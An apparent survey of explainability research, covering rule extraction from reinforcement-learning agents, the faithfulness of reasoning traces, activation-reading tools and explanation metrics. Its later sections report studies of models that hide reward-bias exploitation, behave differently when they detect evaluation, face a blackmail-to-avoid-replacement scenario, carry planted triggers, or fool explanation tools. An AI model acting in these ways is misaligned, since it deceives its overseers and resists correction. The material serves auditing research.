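*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from recordings of trained agents. Inductive logic programming searches for short logical rules that reproduce a set of examples. People first supply terms for the situation and the actions. Each recorded step then becomes an example in which the rules should produce the agent's action and no other. The researchers applied this method to a car crossing a road junction, robots in a simulated warehouse, and a game in which two agents guard a goal against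 a third.

Some of the warehouse rules make obvious sense, such as the one that moves a robot carrying nothing forward if a shelf due for delivery is at most one square to the north. Another rule moves a robot carrying such a shelf forward whenever the other robot is to the east, but this looks more like a coincidence in the recordings than a strategy.

Veronese and colleagues measure how well the rules fit by calculating how often the rules produce an action on the steps where the agent performed it. They call this the activation rate. For the two warehouse robots, it rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent at the end, so the rules still missed most of the robots' actions.

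Even 30 per cent is generous, because the rules can produce several actions at once. If a robot is carrying a shelf for delivery, and both a delivery point and the other robot are to the east, the published rules produce both "forward" and "turn right", and either action counts as a match. Useless rules that always allowed every action would have an activation rate of 100 per cent, so the measure is not comparable with fidelity. The main text also gives no task score to show whether the rules could run the warehouse.

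The rules captured loading a shelf much better than they captured movement, probably because a robot can reach the same place in many ways. For example, it can turn right by turning left three times. The loading rules also held up fairly well in larger warehouses. Veronese and colleagues inferred from changes in the extracted rules that the agents' policies kept changing after their rewards had levelled off. Because the rules miss so much, some of that change may come from the extraction.

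### A proof about the surrogate

Bastani and colleagues extracted trees mainly because software can prove facts about a tree much more easily than about a network. For five states in Pong, they calculated how far the inputs could shift before the tree changed its action. Each calculation took under 3 seconds. The same check on a network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states, and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

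They also built a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent, so the player loses only by missing the ball. In testing, a network and a 31-node tree extracted from it both survived for the maximum of 250 steps. A solver then searched every permitted starting position and found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it.

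The network didn't have this flaw, so an engineer who treated the tree as an explanation of the network would have looked for a fault in the wrong system. Bastani and colleagues fixed the tree by adding one node at the top, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The proof doesn't cover the network, which might fail from some other position nobody has tried. To benefit from the proof, the engineer has to run the tree instead of the network.

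### Steering a network with symbols

*SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets mobile network operators keep a learned policy but overrule some of its decisions. The researchers tested it on two kinds of controller trained by reinforcement learning. One divides radio capacity among types of traffic, and the other decides which of seven users an antenna array should serve at each moment.

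SymbXRL translates the controller's numbers into logical terms. For example, inc(users, Q4) means the number of users has risen and is now in the top quarter of the values seen so far. It then draws a graph whose nodes are symbolic actions and whose links show how often one action follows another. For the controller that divides capacity, the graph needs at most 180 nodes, compared with 31,752 for an earlier method that used the raw numbers. In the graph for one version of the scheduling controller, 58 per cent of decisions for one group of users were to serve as many of them as possible.

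This graph summarises behaviour but can't replace the controller, because it doesn't give an action for each state. Duttagupta and colleagues didn't report a fidelity figure or test whether operators understood the graphs.

SymbXRL steers a controller by looking up earlier situations whose symbolic descriptions resemble the current one. If a different action earned more reward in one of them, the system uses that action instead of the controller's choice. Over ten test episodes with the scheduling controller, this raised total reward by a median of 11.76 per cent. METIS, an earlier method that uses decision trees, raised it by 0.07 per cent.

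Operators can also impose rules. In one test, Duttagupta and colleagues added the term notSchedule(6), which banned the controller from serving user 6 for about 500 time steps. SymbXRL searched for similar moments when the controller had not served user 6 and reused the action that had earned the most reward. This earned more total reward than the original controller did. When the researchers instead deleted user 6 from each decision, reward fell quickly because the remaining users were no longer a good combination.

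Steering also compensated for shorter training. A controller trained for 68 episodes, with steering switched on a quarter of the way through the test, finished ahead of an unsteered controller trained for 205 episodes. The comparison didn't include a steered 205-episode controller, so it doesn't show that longer training is unnecessary.

The tests show that a memory of past rewards can improve this controller, but they don't isolate the contribution of the symbols. Searching for similar situations using the raw numbers might have improved it as much, though operators would have had no simple way to write the rule about user 6. SymbXRL can reuse only actions that the controller has already tried, so an operator who wants something new would need to retrain the controller or write the new behaviour by hand.

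## Can language models put neural reasoning into words?

Extracting rules from a network requires someone to supply the terms. Language models already write in words, so they might be able to explain neural reasoning without that preparation. Many write a reasoning trace before their final answer, and people often read it as a record of how the model reached that answer. Researchers have also trained language models, called activation verbalisers, to describe another model's activations in words. Either kind of text may be plausible (convincing to people) without being faithful (describing what in fact produced the answer).

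### Traces that software can check

The traces of large commercial models can run for pages of ordinary English, and there is no agreed standard for a correct step. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore trained small language models on a task where software can check every step. For each maze on a 30-by-30 grid, the models had to write a trace and then a path from the start to the goal. Each model had about 380 million parameters and started from random values, so everything it learned about mazes came from the researchers' data.

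The example traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always takes the cell n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to that cell, and h(n) is the distance from the cell to the goal across and down the grid, ignoring walls. A cell that is 6 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal, has a value of 6 + 5 = 11. The trace records each cell that A* adds to the list and each cell it takes off, along with g and h.

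A checking program replays the trace a model writes. It rejects the trace if a step enters a wall, adds a cell that doesn't border the one just explored, or explores a cell that isn't on the list. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal or leads to a different path from the one in the answer.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on 500,000 mazes without loops and another on 500,000 grids with randomly scattered walls, where loops can occur. The first model found a correct path in 79.9 per cent of new mazes without loops, and 97.7 per cent of those correct answers followed a valid trace. The second found a correct path in 56.2 per cent of new grids with scattered walls, and just over 80 per cent of those correct answers followed a valid trace.

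The link between correct answers and valid traces was weaker for searches longer than those in training. A third model learned from traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, the words and symbols that a language model reads and writes one at a time. On new problems with traces in that range, 87.9 per cent of its correct answers followed valid traces. On problems that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found a correct path 16.2 per cent of the time, and barely half of those answers followed a valid trace.

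Valmeekam and colleagues argue that if the traces had the meaning people read into them, every correct answer would follow a valid trace. This standard is strict because one bad step among thousands makes a trace invalid, and people also reach right answers despite slips in their working. The results for mazes without loops would fit a model that follows A* and occasionally slips, but the researchers' next experiment is much harder to explain that way.

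### Training on traces from other mazes

The researchers shuffled the training data so that each maze kept its correct path but had a trace from a different maze. The table gives the share of test mazes solved by a model trained on the original traces and by one trained on the shuffled traces. Neither model had seen the caves in training, which are grids with open chambers and looping corridors.

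| Training mazes | Test mazes | Solved after correct traces | Solved after shuffled traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | No loops | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops | Caves | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Scattered walls | Scattered walls | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Scattered walls | Caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they solved more mazes in all four of these comparisons. A model trained on paths alone solved only 10 per cent of the loop-free mazes. Writing a trace therefore made a large difference, but the trace didn't have to be about the maze being solved.

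In a smaller experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues varied the share of shuffled traces. Accuracy fell when they shuffled a few traces and recovered as the share neared 100%. They conclude that the model benefits more from consistent traces than from correct ones.

Commercial reasoning models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the answers. When the researchers added this stage, the accuracy of the model trained on grids with scattered walls rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent on such grids, but the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. For the model trained on mazes without loops, that share rose by about one percentage point. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make a model more accurate while making its traces less reliable as accounts of a search.

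A long trace is also an unreliable sign that the model is working harder on a harder problem, though people often read it that way. The model trained on mazes without loops did write longer traces on such mazes when A* needed a longer search, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means that the two orderings match exactly. On grids with scattered walls, the correlation was 0.02. Unfamiliar problems made the traces longer even when they were trivial. When the researchers gave this model 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, it solved 5 and often kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

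These experiments show that a trace can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. They don't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores their content, because the models trained on shuffled traces never had relevant content to use. Mazes also differ greatly from the questions people ask commercial models. Valmeekam and colleagues found largely consistent results when they fine-tuned a larger, pretrained model on the same task. They also cite companion work on question answering, including a 2025 study by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati on whether traces that people can follow more easily also produce better models. They think this work gives some support to the idea that any readable meaning in a trace may be a coincidence of the training data.

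How could the trace of one maze help to solve another? Valmeekam and colleagues offer a speculative answer. For a given task T, there may be some extra text A that makes the model more likely to succeed:

P(correct answer, given T and A) > P(correct answer, given T alone)

Training could teach a model to write an A that works, but this inequality doesn't require A to make sense to people. The researchers point out that strings of gibberish can also change a model's behaviour. People use them, for example, to get around a model's safety training.

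### A trace as stored state

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to stop calling these texts "reasoning" or "thinking". They object, for example, to the excitement over the word "aha" in the traces of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When R1 writes "aha", its next step of computation differs only in having one more token as input, whereas a person who says it has changed their mind. They also think the metaphor misleads developers. DeepSeek gave R1 extra training partly to stop its traces from mixing English and Chinese. This made the traces easier to read but not necessarily more truthful.

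Kambhampati and colleagues take a narrower position than their title suggests. It covers the trace, meaning the unedited text that a model writes before answering, and excludes summaries written afterwards and commands that the model sends to other software. They deny that an ordinary reader can treat a trace as a logical route to the answer, but they don't object to research on how its tokens help the model.

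Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) agree in *State over Tokens* that a trace is not a faithful explanation, and they try to describe what it does instead. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, you can read the board, think, and add one word. You would write whatever you needed to carry on, perhaps in abbreviations, and leave out most of your thinking, so someone else reading the board could easily misunderstand it.

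A language model works under a similar limit. Let Sₖ be all the text so far and M(Sₖ) the next token the model produces. Then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means adding the token to the end. Anything the model computes in one step is lost to the next unless the model can work it out again from the text. (In practice, software stores some intermediate numbers to save time, but these contain nothing that the model couldn't recompute from the text.) The trace therefore serves as the stored state of a computation that is too long for a single step.

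Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program that computes the sixth number writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It needs the first five numbers to compute the sixth, and changing 14 to 15 would change the answer from 42 to 44. But the list doesn't include the multiplications and additions that produced 42. The program could even add 10 to each of the first five numbers when it writes them and subtract 10 when it reads them back. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24 and still get the right answer. A reader who didn't know about the added 10 would misread all five numbers.

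This account explains how a model can depend on a trace that misleads people. It also qualifies the argument about "aha", because a single extra token can affect everything that follows, whatever the word means to a reader. It doesn't settle whether, in the shuffled mazes, the model stores information about the real maze in a private code or the trace stores nothing useful. Levy and colleagues note that each extra token, whatever its content, gives the model slightly more computation, so that alone could account for part of the benefit.

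The same account suggests that a trace is more likely to be informative when a problem requires more work than a model can do in one step, because some intermediate results then have to pass through the text. The text may still use words in unusual senses, but most training data uses them in their ordinary senses, and on mazes like those in its training data the first model wrote valid traces for nearly all its correct answers. For an unfamiliar problem, it is safer to check the answer itself, as Valmeekam and colleagues recommend for critical uses. Changing a step in the trace can show that the answer depends on the text, but not what the text represents in the model's computation.

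### Asking questions about activations

Another approach is to read the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of the text it writes. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about these numbers. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine, called the target. The user runs text through the target and records its activations at one layer. The oracle then receives a prompt with a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive opinion.

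Early in the oracle's own processing, the software adds each recorded activation v to the oracle's activation h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows. This scaling makes the added arrow as long as h, wherever v came from. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 2), then |h| is 5, v / |v| is (0, 1), and h′ is (3, 9).

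Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples whose answers came from the source text. Some questions were about the target's instructions, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a passage, or requests for up to 20 of the tokens before or after it.

The important tests used information that was missing from the text. In one, other researchers had trained 20 models to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another, the researchers trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave them only a person's name. Oracles for three open models were right about 14 per cent of the time when asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, compared with about 5 per cent for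 untrained oracles. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time.

These results show that an oracle can use activations to extract facts that nobody could find in the prompt, but that it is usually wrong on such questions. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty. On one of three tests of secret-keeping, the researchers got better results without the activations, by having the target continue a text that began "The secret is".

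The question can also influence the answer. Asking whether a model "thinks the user is Russian", for example, already supplies a plausible answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording the question could move the scores by 10 per cent in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it made up a reason involving memorable brand names.

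### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder needs no question. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the target. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training adjusts both to minimise

L = average of |h − ĥ|²

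where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as a fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can do well on this score without being readable English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on a Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from the style of those summaries. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. They also checked the finished descriptions for a hidden code. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French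 reduced the score only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The most persuasive example concerns a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, which sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one such conversation, the verbaliser's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found independent confirmation in prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

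Editing a description can also change what the target does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the descriptions at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed these references from a rabbit to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the target's activation. The change worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

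That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, so a second test used an edit that didn't name the desired output. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number and also gave it a hidden formula that awarded points for even ones. It nearly always chose an even number and never mentioned the points. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, odd answers became much more common.

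Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions follow the arithmetic of activations in four open models. They took word pairs such as man and king, woman and queen, and computed

activation(king) + activation(woman) − activation(man)

The verbaliser had never seen such combinations in training. Across about 30,000 of these sums, its descriptions named the fourth word, here "queen", 80 to 87 per cent of the time, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The activation of "woman" alone might lead the verbaliser to name "queen", so the researchers also looked only at cases where the third word's activation never produced the fourth word. The verbaliser still named the fourth word in 77 to 82 per cent of descriptions. These figures are for activations that come from the words themselves.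 At one later position in the prompt, the verbaliser named none of the words for any model.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also subtracted a model's activations from those of a version trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the difference revealed most of the secret words tested. Their results show that the descriptions depend on the activation's contents, which is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

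### Suspicions that the model doesn't write down

Anthropic used autoencoders to audit Opus 4.6 before releasing it. One concern was that the model might recognise a safety test and behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the autoencoder's description of any of them referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5 per cent of responses in 10 of 16 sets of tests. In seven of those ten, the model's own text never mentioned being tested. They flagged only two of 50 conversations from real programming work, and both were about designing evaluations.

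The measure also changed as the researchers expected. Rewriting the test prompts to look more like ordinary requests tended to lower it, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. Adding a signal that represented being tested to the activations raised it, and subtracting that signal lowered it. Flagging any one of 50 tokens is an arbitrary rule, so the percentages have no direct interpretation, but they are useful for comparing one set of tests with another.

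In one test, reading the model's own text worked better than reading the descriptions. The scenario gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. The model's text mentioned suspecting a test more often than the descriptions did. Sampling explains part of this, since 50 tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long response. But even tokens right beside the remark produced descriptions with no sign of suspicion. An auditor who dismissed the model's text as meaningless would have missed this evidence.

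Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave autoencoders to automated investigators. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on an invented study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Investigators with an autoencoder could discover the target's underlying motive without seeing the training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. It also didn't help when they could search the part of the data that contained the invented study, because searching for "reward model" found the study almost immediately.

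### False statements and blind spots

Descriptions often contain false statements about the target's input text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such errors was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the rebuilt activations became more accurate and the quality of the writing declined.

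Broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and confirm what they find by other means. This works well for statements about the text, which anyone can check, but is less reassuring for statements about the target's motives, because a false idea could also recur.

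A missing concept is harder to notice than a false statement. Each autoencoder is trained on a single layer, and the one that helped expose the motive in Haiku 3.5 used a layer just before the middle of the network. Descriptions from another, trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, often included the target's specific biases but never connected them with reward models. An auditor with only the second autoencoder would have learned that the target puts chocolate in recipes, but not why. If a description omits a concept, that is therefore weak evidence that the target doesn't use it.

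### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the training score doesn't test whether a description is an explanation. A description gets a good score if it lets the reconstructor find the right activation, even if it misstates what that activation does.

They give the example of a state that is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". One description might contain only that fact. A second might add that the model is deciding to soften bad news, and a third might add instead that it is estimating the reader's social class. Suppose the activation is (4, 3) and the reconstructor turns all three descriptions into (4, 2). Each has a squared error of 1, so the score can't distinguish a true addition from a false one. If either addition moves the result to (4, 2.5), the error falls to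 0.25, so a false addition improves the score as much as a true one.

An experiment on the target could separate them. If the internal state softens bad news, suppressing it should make the model deliver bad news more bluntly. Šekrst and Geld compare this with earlier research in which a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an internal feature for Texas and tested its role in producing the answer by replacing it with one for California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A description such as "the Lone Star State" would identify Texas equally well but wouldn't explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

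The rabbit and reward edits seem to count against this argument, since changing the words changed the behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new words led the reconstructor to a different activation, and that the evidence for this activation's effect was the target's behaviour, not the reconstruction score. They also think the results allow a weaker reading, in which adding the edited activation could work like adding a sentence to the prompt saying that even numbers lose points. On that reading, the results would show that the state influences the choice, but not that it is a "belief" about reward.

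They interpret the tests of evaluation awareness similarly. A state that represented only a prompt's artificial style would also change when researchers made the prompt more realistic. The researchers can establish that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they would need more evidence to claim that the model believes it is being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that true statements raise the score more than false ones. When they deleted individual statements from descriptions, deleting true ones worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But they deleted only statements about the text, not about the target's reasoning. Deleting false statements on a related subject also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false ones, as one would expect if the score measures closeness to the right activation.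 The flat rate of false statements during training also suggests that it does.

Šekrst and Geld make a conceptual argument without new experiments, so they don't show how often descriptions misstate a state's role. Their objection is weakest in cases such as the Russian replies, where investigators could confirm the description from the training data, and strongest for hidden motives in a released model. People would most like to use a verbaliser in those cases, but nobody has planted a known motive to check its descriptions against.

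### Words the model is ready to use

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that make a particular word more likely in the target model's own output, either immediately or later. They did this without training a second model to write descriptions. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these activations to the small part of human brain activity that people can put into words, unlike the activity that adjusts their posture.

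Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation at one layer would alter the activations at the last layer, just before the model picks a word. The size of this effect depends on the prompt, so the researchers average it over a thousand prompts:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

where hₗ is the activation at layer l, and h_final is the last-layer activation at the same position or a later one. Multiplying an activation by Jₗ, and then applying the target's usual step for scoring words, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging matters because an activation might lead to some word in one unusual prompt, while the researchers want words that it tends to promote in general.

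When asked to count to five while introspecting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply counted. The lens's word lists along the way included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the version of Haiku 3.5 that exploited reward models, the corresponding finding would be a word for its motive. In a model trained to cater to reward models' biases, the lens did show "reward" and "bias".

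 Where the researchers had trained a model to write malicious code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick".

Gurnee and colleagues also tested what these representations do by suppressing them. The model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests the lists included "fake" or "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour the model had not otherwise shown. This is the kind of intervention Šekrst and Geld ask for, because it examines how a state affects the target itself.

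In another experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, although the researchers had not trained that behaviour directly. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lists, and removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement. In this case, the same internal states affected both what the model was ready to say and how it behaved.

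The lens doesn't capture most of what a model's activations represent, and in roughly the first third of the layers its ranked lists are mostly unreadable. The basic version also handles only words that form a single token. A ranked list has no grammar, so "reward" near the top doesn't indicate whether the model is seeking a reward, avoiding one or reading about one. To find out, researchers have to change the representation and watch what the model does.

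## How can one tell whether an explanation is true, and whether it helps?

People's approval shows that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful. The two often go together, since people who know a task can spot a silly reason. But developers can deliberately build a system whose explanations are plausible but unfaithful, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020 in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*.

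### A classifier built to look innocent

SHAP, like LIME, explains a decision by trying the model on altered copies of the input, and it divides the credit for the decision among the features. Many of these altered copies don't look like real cases. Shuffling the entries in a defendant's record, for example, can produce a 19-year-old with 30 prior convictions. A developer can therefore train a detector to recognise altered records and build a classifier with two parts:

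answer(x) = biased model's answer, if x looks real; harmless model's answer, if x looks altered

Slack and colleagues built a classifier for data on defendants that decided real cases with a model based on race. When its detector recognised an input as one of LIME's altered copies, the classifier used a harmless model instead. If the detector recognises 950 of 1,000 altered copies, only 50 of the answers that LIME uses come from the model that decides real cases. LIME's explanations pointed to a feature that had nothing to do with the decisions in real cases.

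Checking how well LIME's weighted sum fits the altered copies wouldn't reveal the trick, because the harmless model produced most of the answers for those copies. An auditor would do better to take real records and change only the defendant's race. These records would still look real, so the detector would probably send them to the biased model, and the decisions would change.

Unfamiliar inputs can also mislead people when nobody intends to deceive them. Madsen and colleagues point out that replacing a word with a blank may give a model text unlike anything in its training data. Its output may then change because the input is strange, which says little about the word's role. They therefore set two conditions for a faithful account of what influenced an output. The first is agreement:

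|actual change in the output − change predicted from the explanation| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the error that the user will tolerate. The second is validity, which means that training must have prepared the model for inputs altered in this way. Their own model, Steerling-8B, learned by filling in hidden words, so a missing word is familiar to it. Madsen and colleagues work for the company that built Steerling and have an interest in finding fault with post hoc methods, but the classifier with two parts shows that the validity condition matters.

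### Changing the stated reason

Kambhampati requires that a decision change when its stated reason no longer holds, which suggests testing an explanation by removing the reason and checking whether the decision changes. The test can fail when a decision has more than one adequate reason.

A lender might use a model that scores the case for refusing a loan. Every applicant starts at 0.1. The model adds 0.5 if the applicant has missed payments, large debts or both, and 0.3 for a short job history. The lender refuses anyone who scores 0.7 or more, so it refuses an applicant with all three problems, who scores 0.9. American law requires the lender to tell her the principal reasons for the refusal.

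Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several published tests that could apply here. Sufficiency keeps only the cited reason and measures how far the score falls, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness removes the cited reason and keeps everything else, so a large fall is good. For this applicant, the tests rank two possible explanations in opposite orders:

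| Cited reason | Score with only this reason | Fall (sufficiency) | Score without this reason | Fall (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short job history | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

"Missed payments" does better on sufficiency, and "short job history" does better on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct. Missed payments contribute more to the score on their own, but clearing them wouldn't help this applicant because her debts would keep the score at 0.9. With a longer job history, she would get the loan. If she wants to know what to change, comprehensiveness is the better test.

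A third test, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each feature a weight. It is the average over many trial changes I of

(φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

where φ is the list of weights, s(x) is the model's score for the original input, and s(x − I) is its score after the change. The test compares the fall that the weights predict with the actual fall, so a lower result is better. Suppose an explanation gives missed payments a weight of 0.5 and debts a weight of 0. If the tester removes only the missed payments, the weights predict a fall of 0.5 but the score doesn't move, for a squared error of 0.25. If the tester removes the missed payments and the debts together, the prediction is exactly right. The result therefore depends on how often the tester removes both at once.

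Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete. Someone still has to decide which changes to try, what counts as a good response, and how to combine the results, and has to justify these decisions by the explanation's purpose. They examined one American bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in its refusal notices, and found that the legal setting supported some of the bank's decisions and left others open. A company that picks its own test has some control over which explanation passes, and Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work warning that providers can use this sort of freedom to select explanations that are hard to contest.

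### Predicting what the system will do

A true explanation should help someone predict what the system will do in situations they haven't seen. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests this with a benchmark of 41 scenarios, each with a model, a state and a user's question. The user asks why the model did something, what it would do if the situation changed, what would have changed its decision, or what it plans to do. An evaluator then uses the explanation to predict the model's behaviour in edited states. The faithfulness score is the share of these predictions that are correct.

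The edited states depend on what the explanation claims, so a cautious explanation gets an easier test. An explanation of an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that makes one safe claim, such as "it jumps when the skull is about to touch it", could score 100 per cent. One that describes the agent's behaviour throughout the room might get eight of ten claims right and score 80 per cent, though the user learns far more from it. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* acknowledges this problem and reports a separate score for how informative each explanation is.

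A false explanation can also make correct predictions. If an agent always jumps at a certain point on the floor, whether or not the skull is there, "it jumps because of the skull" will predict its jumps correctly until the evaluator removes the skull. It also helps to check how well the evaluator predicts without any explanation, because a language model might predict the jump from prior knowledge of the game, and the explanation would then get the credit.

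### Systems with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a system whose reasons they already know. Kim and colleagues did this with captioned photographs when they tested concept activation vectors. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) did it in *ASQ-IT* with a simulated car on a multi-lane motorway. They trained one policy to drive normally and another to crash into other cars. The first policy controlled the car until a trigger occurred: the car was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. From then on, the second policy controlled it. Anyone who names this trigger has found the true cause of the crashes, because the researchers put it there.

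Planted causes tend to be simpler than learned ones. A trigger made of two facts is either present or absent, whereas a network that learned to drive badly by itself might respond to a mixture of speed, spacing and road position that no short phrase describes. Success on planted causes is therefore good evidence that a method can find simple reasons, but weaker evidence that it can find complicated ones.

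An explanation method that is faithful on one task may also be less faithful on another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored explanations from SHAP and LIME on groups of models that performed about equally well on the same data. On a rank-based measure of faithfulness, where random explanations score about 0, SHAP averaged 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for models of Californian house prices. For models of wine quality, they averaged only 0.29 and 0.31.

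### When several explanations fit equally well

Sometimes more than one explanation passes every available test. The loan example had two reasons for one decision by one model. A different problem arises when several models give the same answers for different reasons. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory explanations for the same input. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model. A user who sees only one could easily mistake it for a fact about the world, such as what makes a borrower risky, when it partly reflects which model training happened to produce.

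Tools for looking inside a network have a similar weakness. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any one time. People then try to name those features. According to work that Madsen and colleagues cite, autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different sets of features, and versions with random features did as well as fully trained ones on some standard measures. A feature can therefore have a convincing name and a good score even if the network doesn't use it.

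Steerling's designers try to limit this variety by fixing the list of concepts before training, so that explanations from separate training runs use the same terms. This makes the explanations easier to compare, but two runs could still learn to rely on different concepts from the list. For an existing model, the practical option is to report every explanation that passes the tests and look for a case where they predict different outputs. A rejected applicant gains more from hearing that either fewer missed payments or less debt would have raised her score than from a notice that mentions only one of them.

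### Getting one's own theory back

In the method of Sreedharan and colleagues, users list the facts they already think are important, and the program can select only from that list. This leaves the method open to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept whatever supports an existing belief.

Suppose a player of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, believes that pushes fail when the box is beside a wall. In her version of the game, they actually fail because a switch is off. She gives the program the concept "box not beside a wall" and never thinks of the switch. If the program happens to sample successful pushes only in the open, it never rules her concept out, and it reports that the push failed because the box was beside a wall. She will probably then believe her theory more firmly, because the program seems to have checked it.

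The confidence figure can still mislead her, because the calculation includes only the concepts on the list. More varied samples would help, and so would concepts from other people, especially people who disagree with her. Combining lists from several students, as Sreedharan and colleagues did for Sokoban, makes it less likely that a fact will be left out.

### What participants preferred and what they learned

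Sreedharan and colleagues also ran three user studies with 100 students in total. In two of them, people saw a plan, a foil and two explanations of why the foil was worse, and chose the one they found more useful. For foils that failed, one explanation named the missing precondition, and the other just showed the state where the action failed and said the action could not be carried out. For foils that cost too much, one explanation related the cost to concepts, and the other listed the exact cost of every step.

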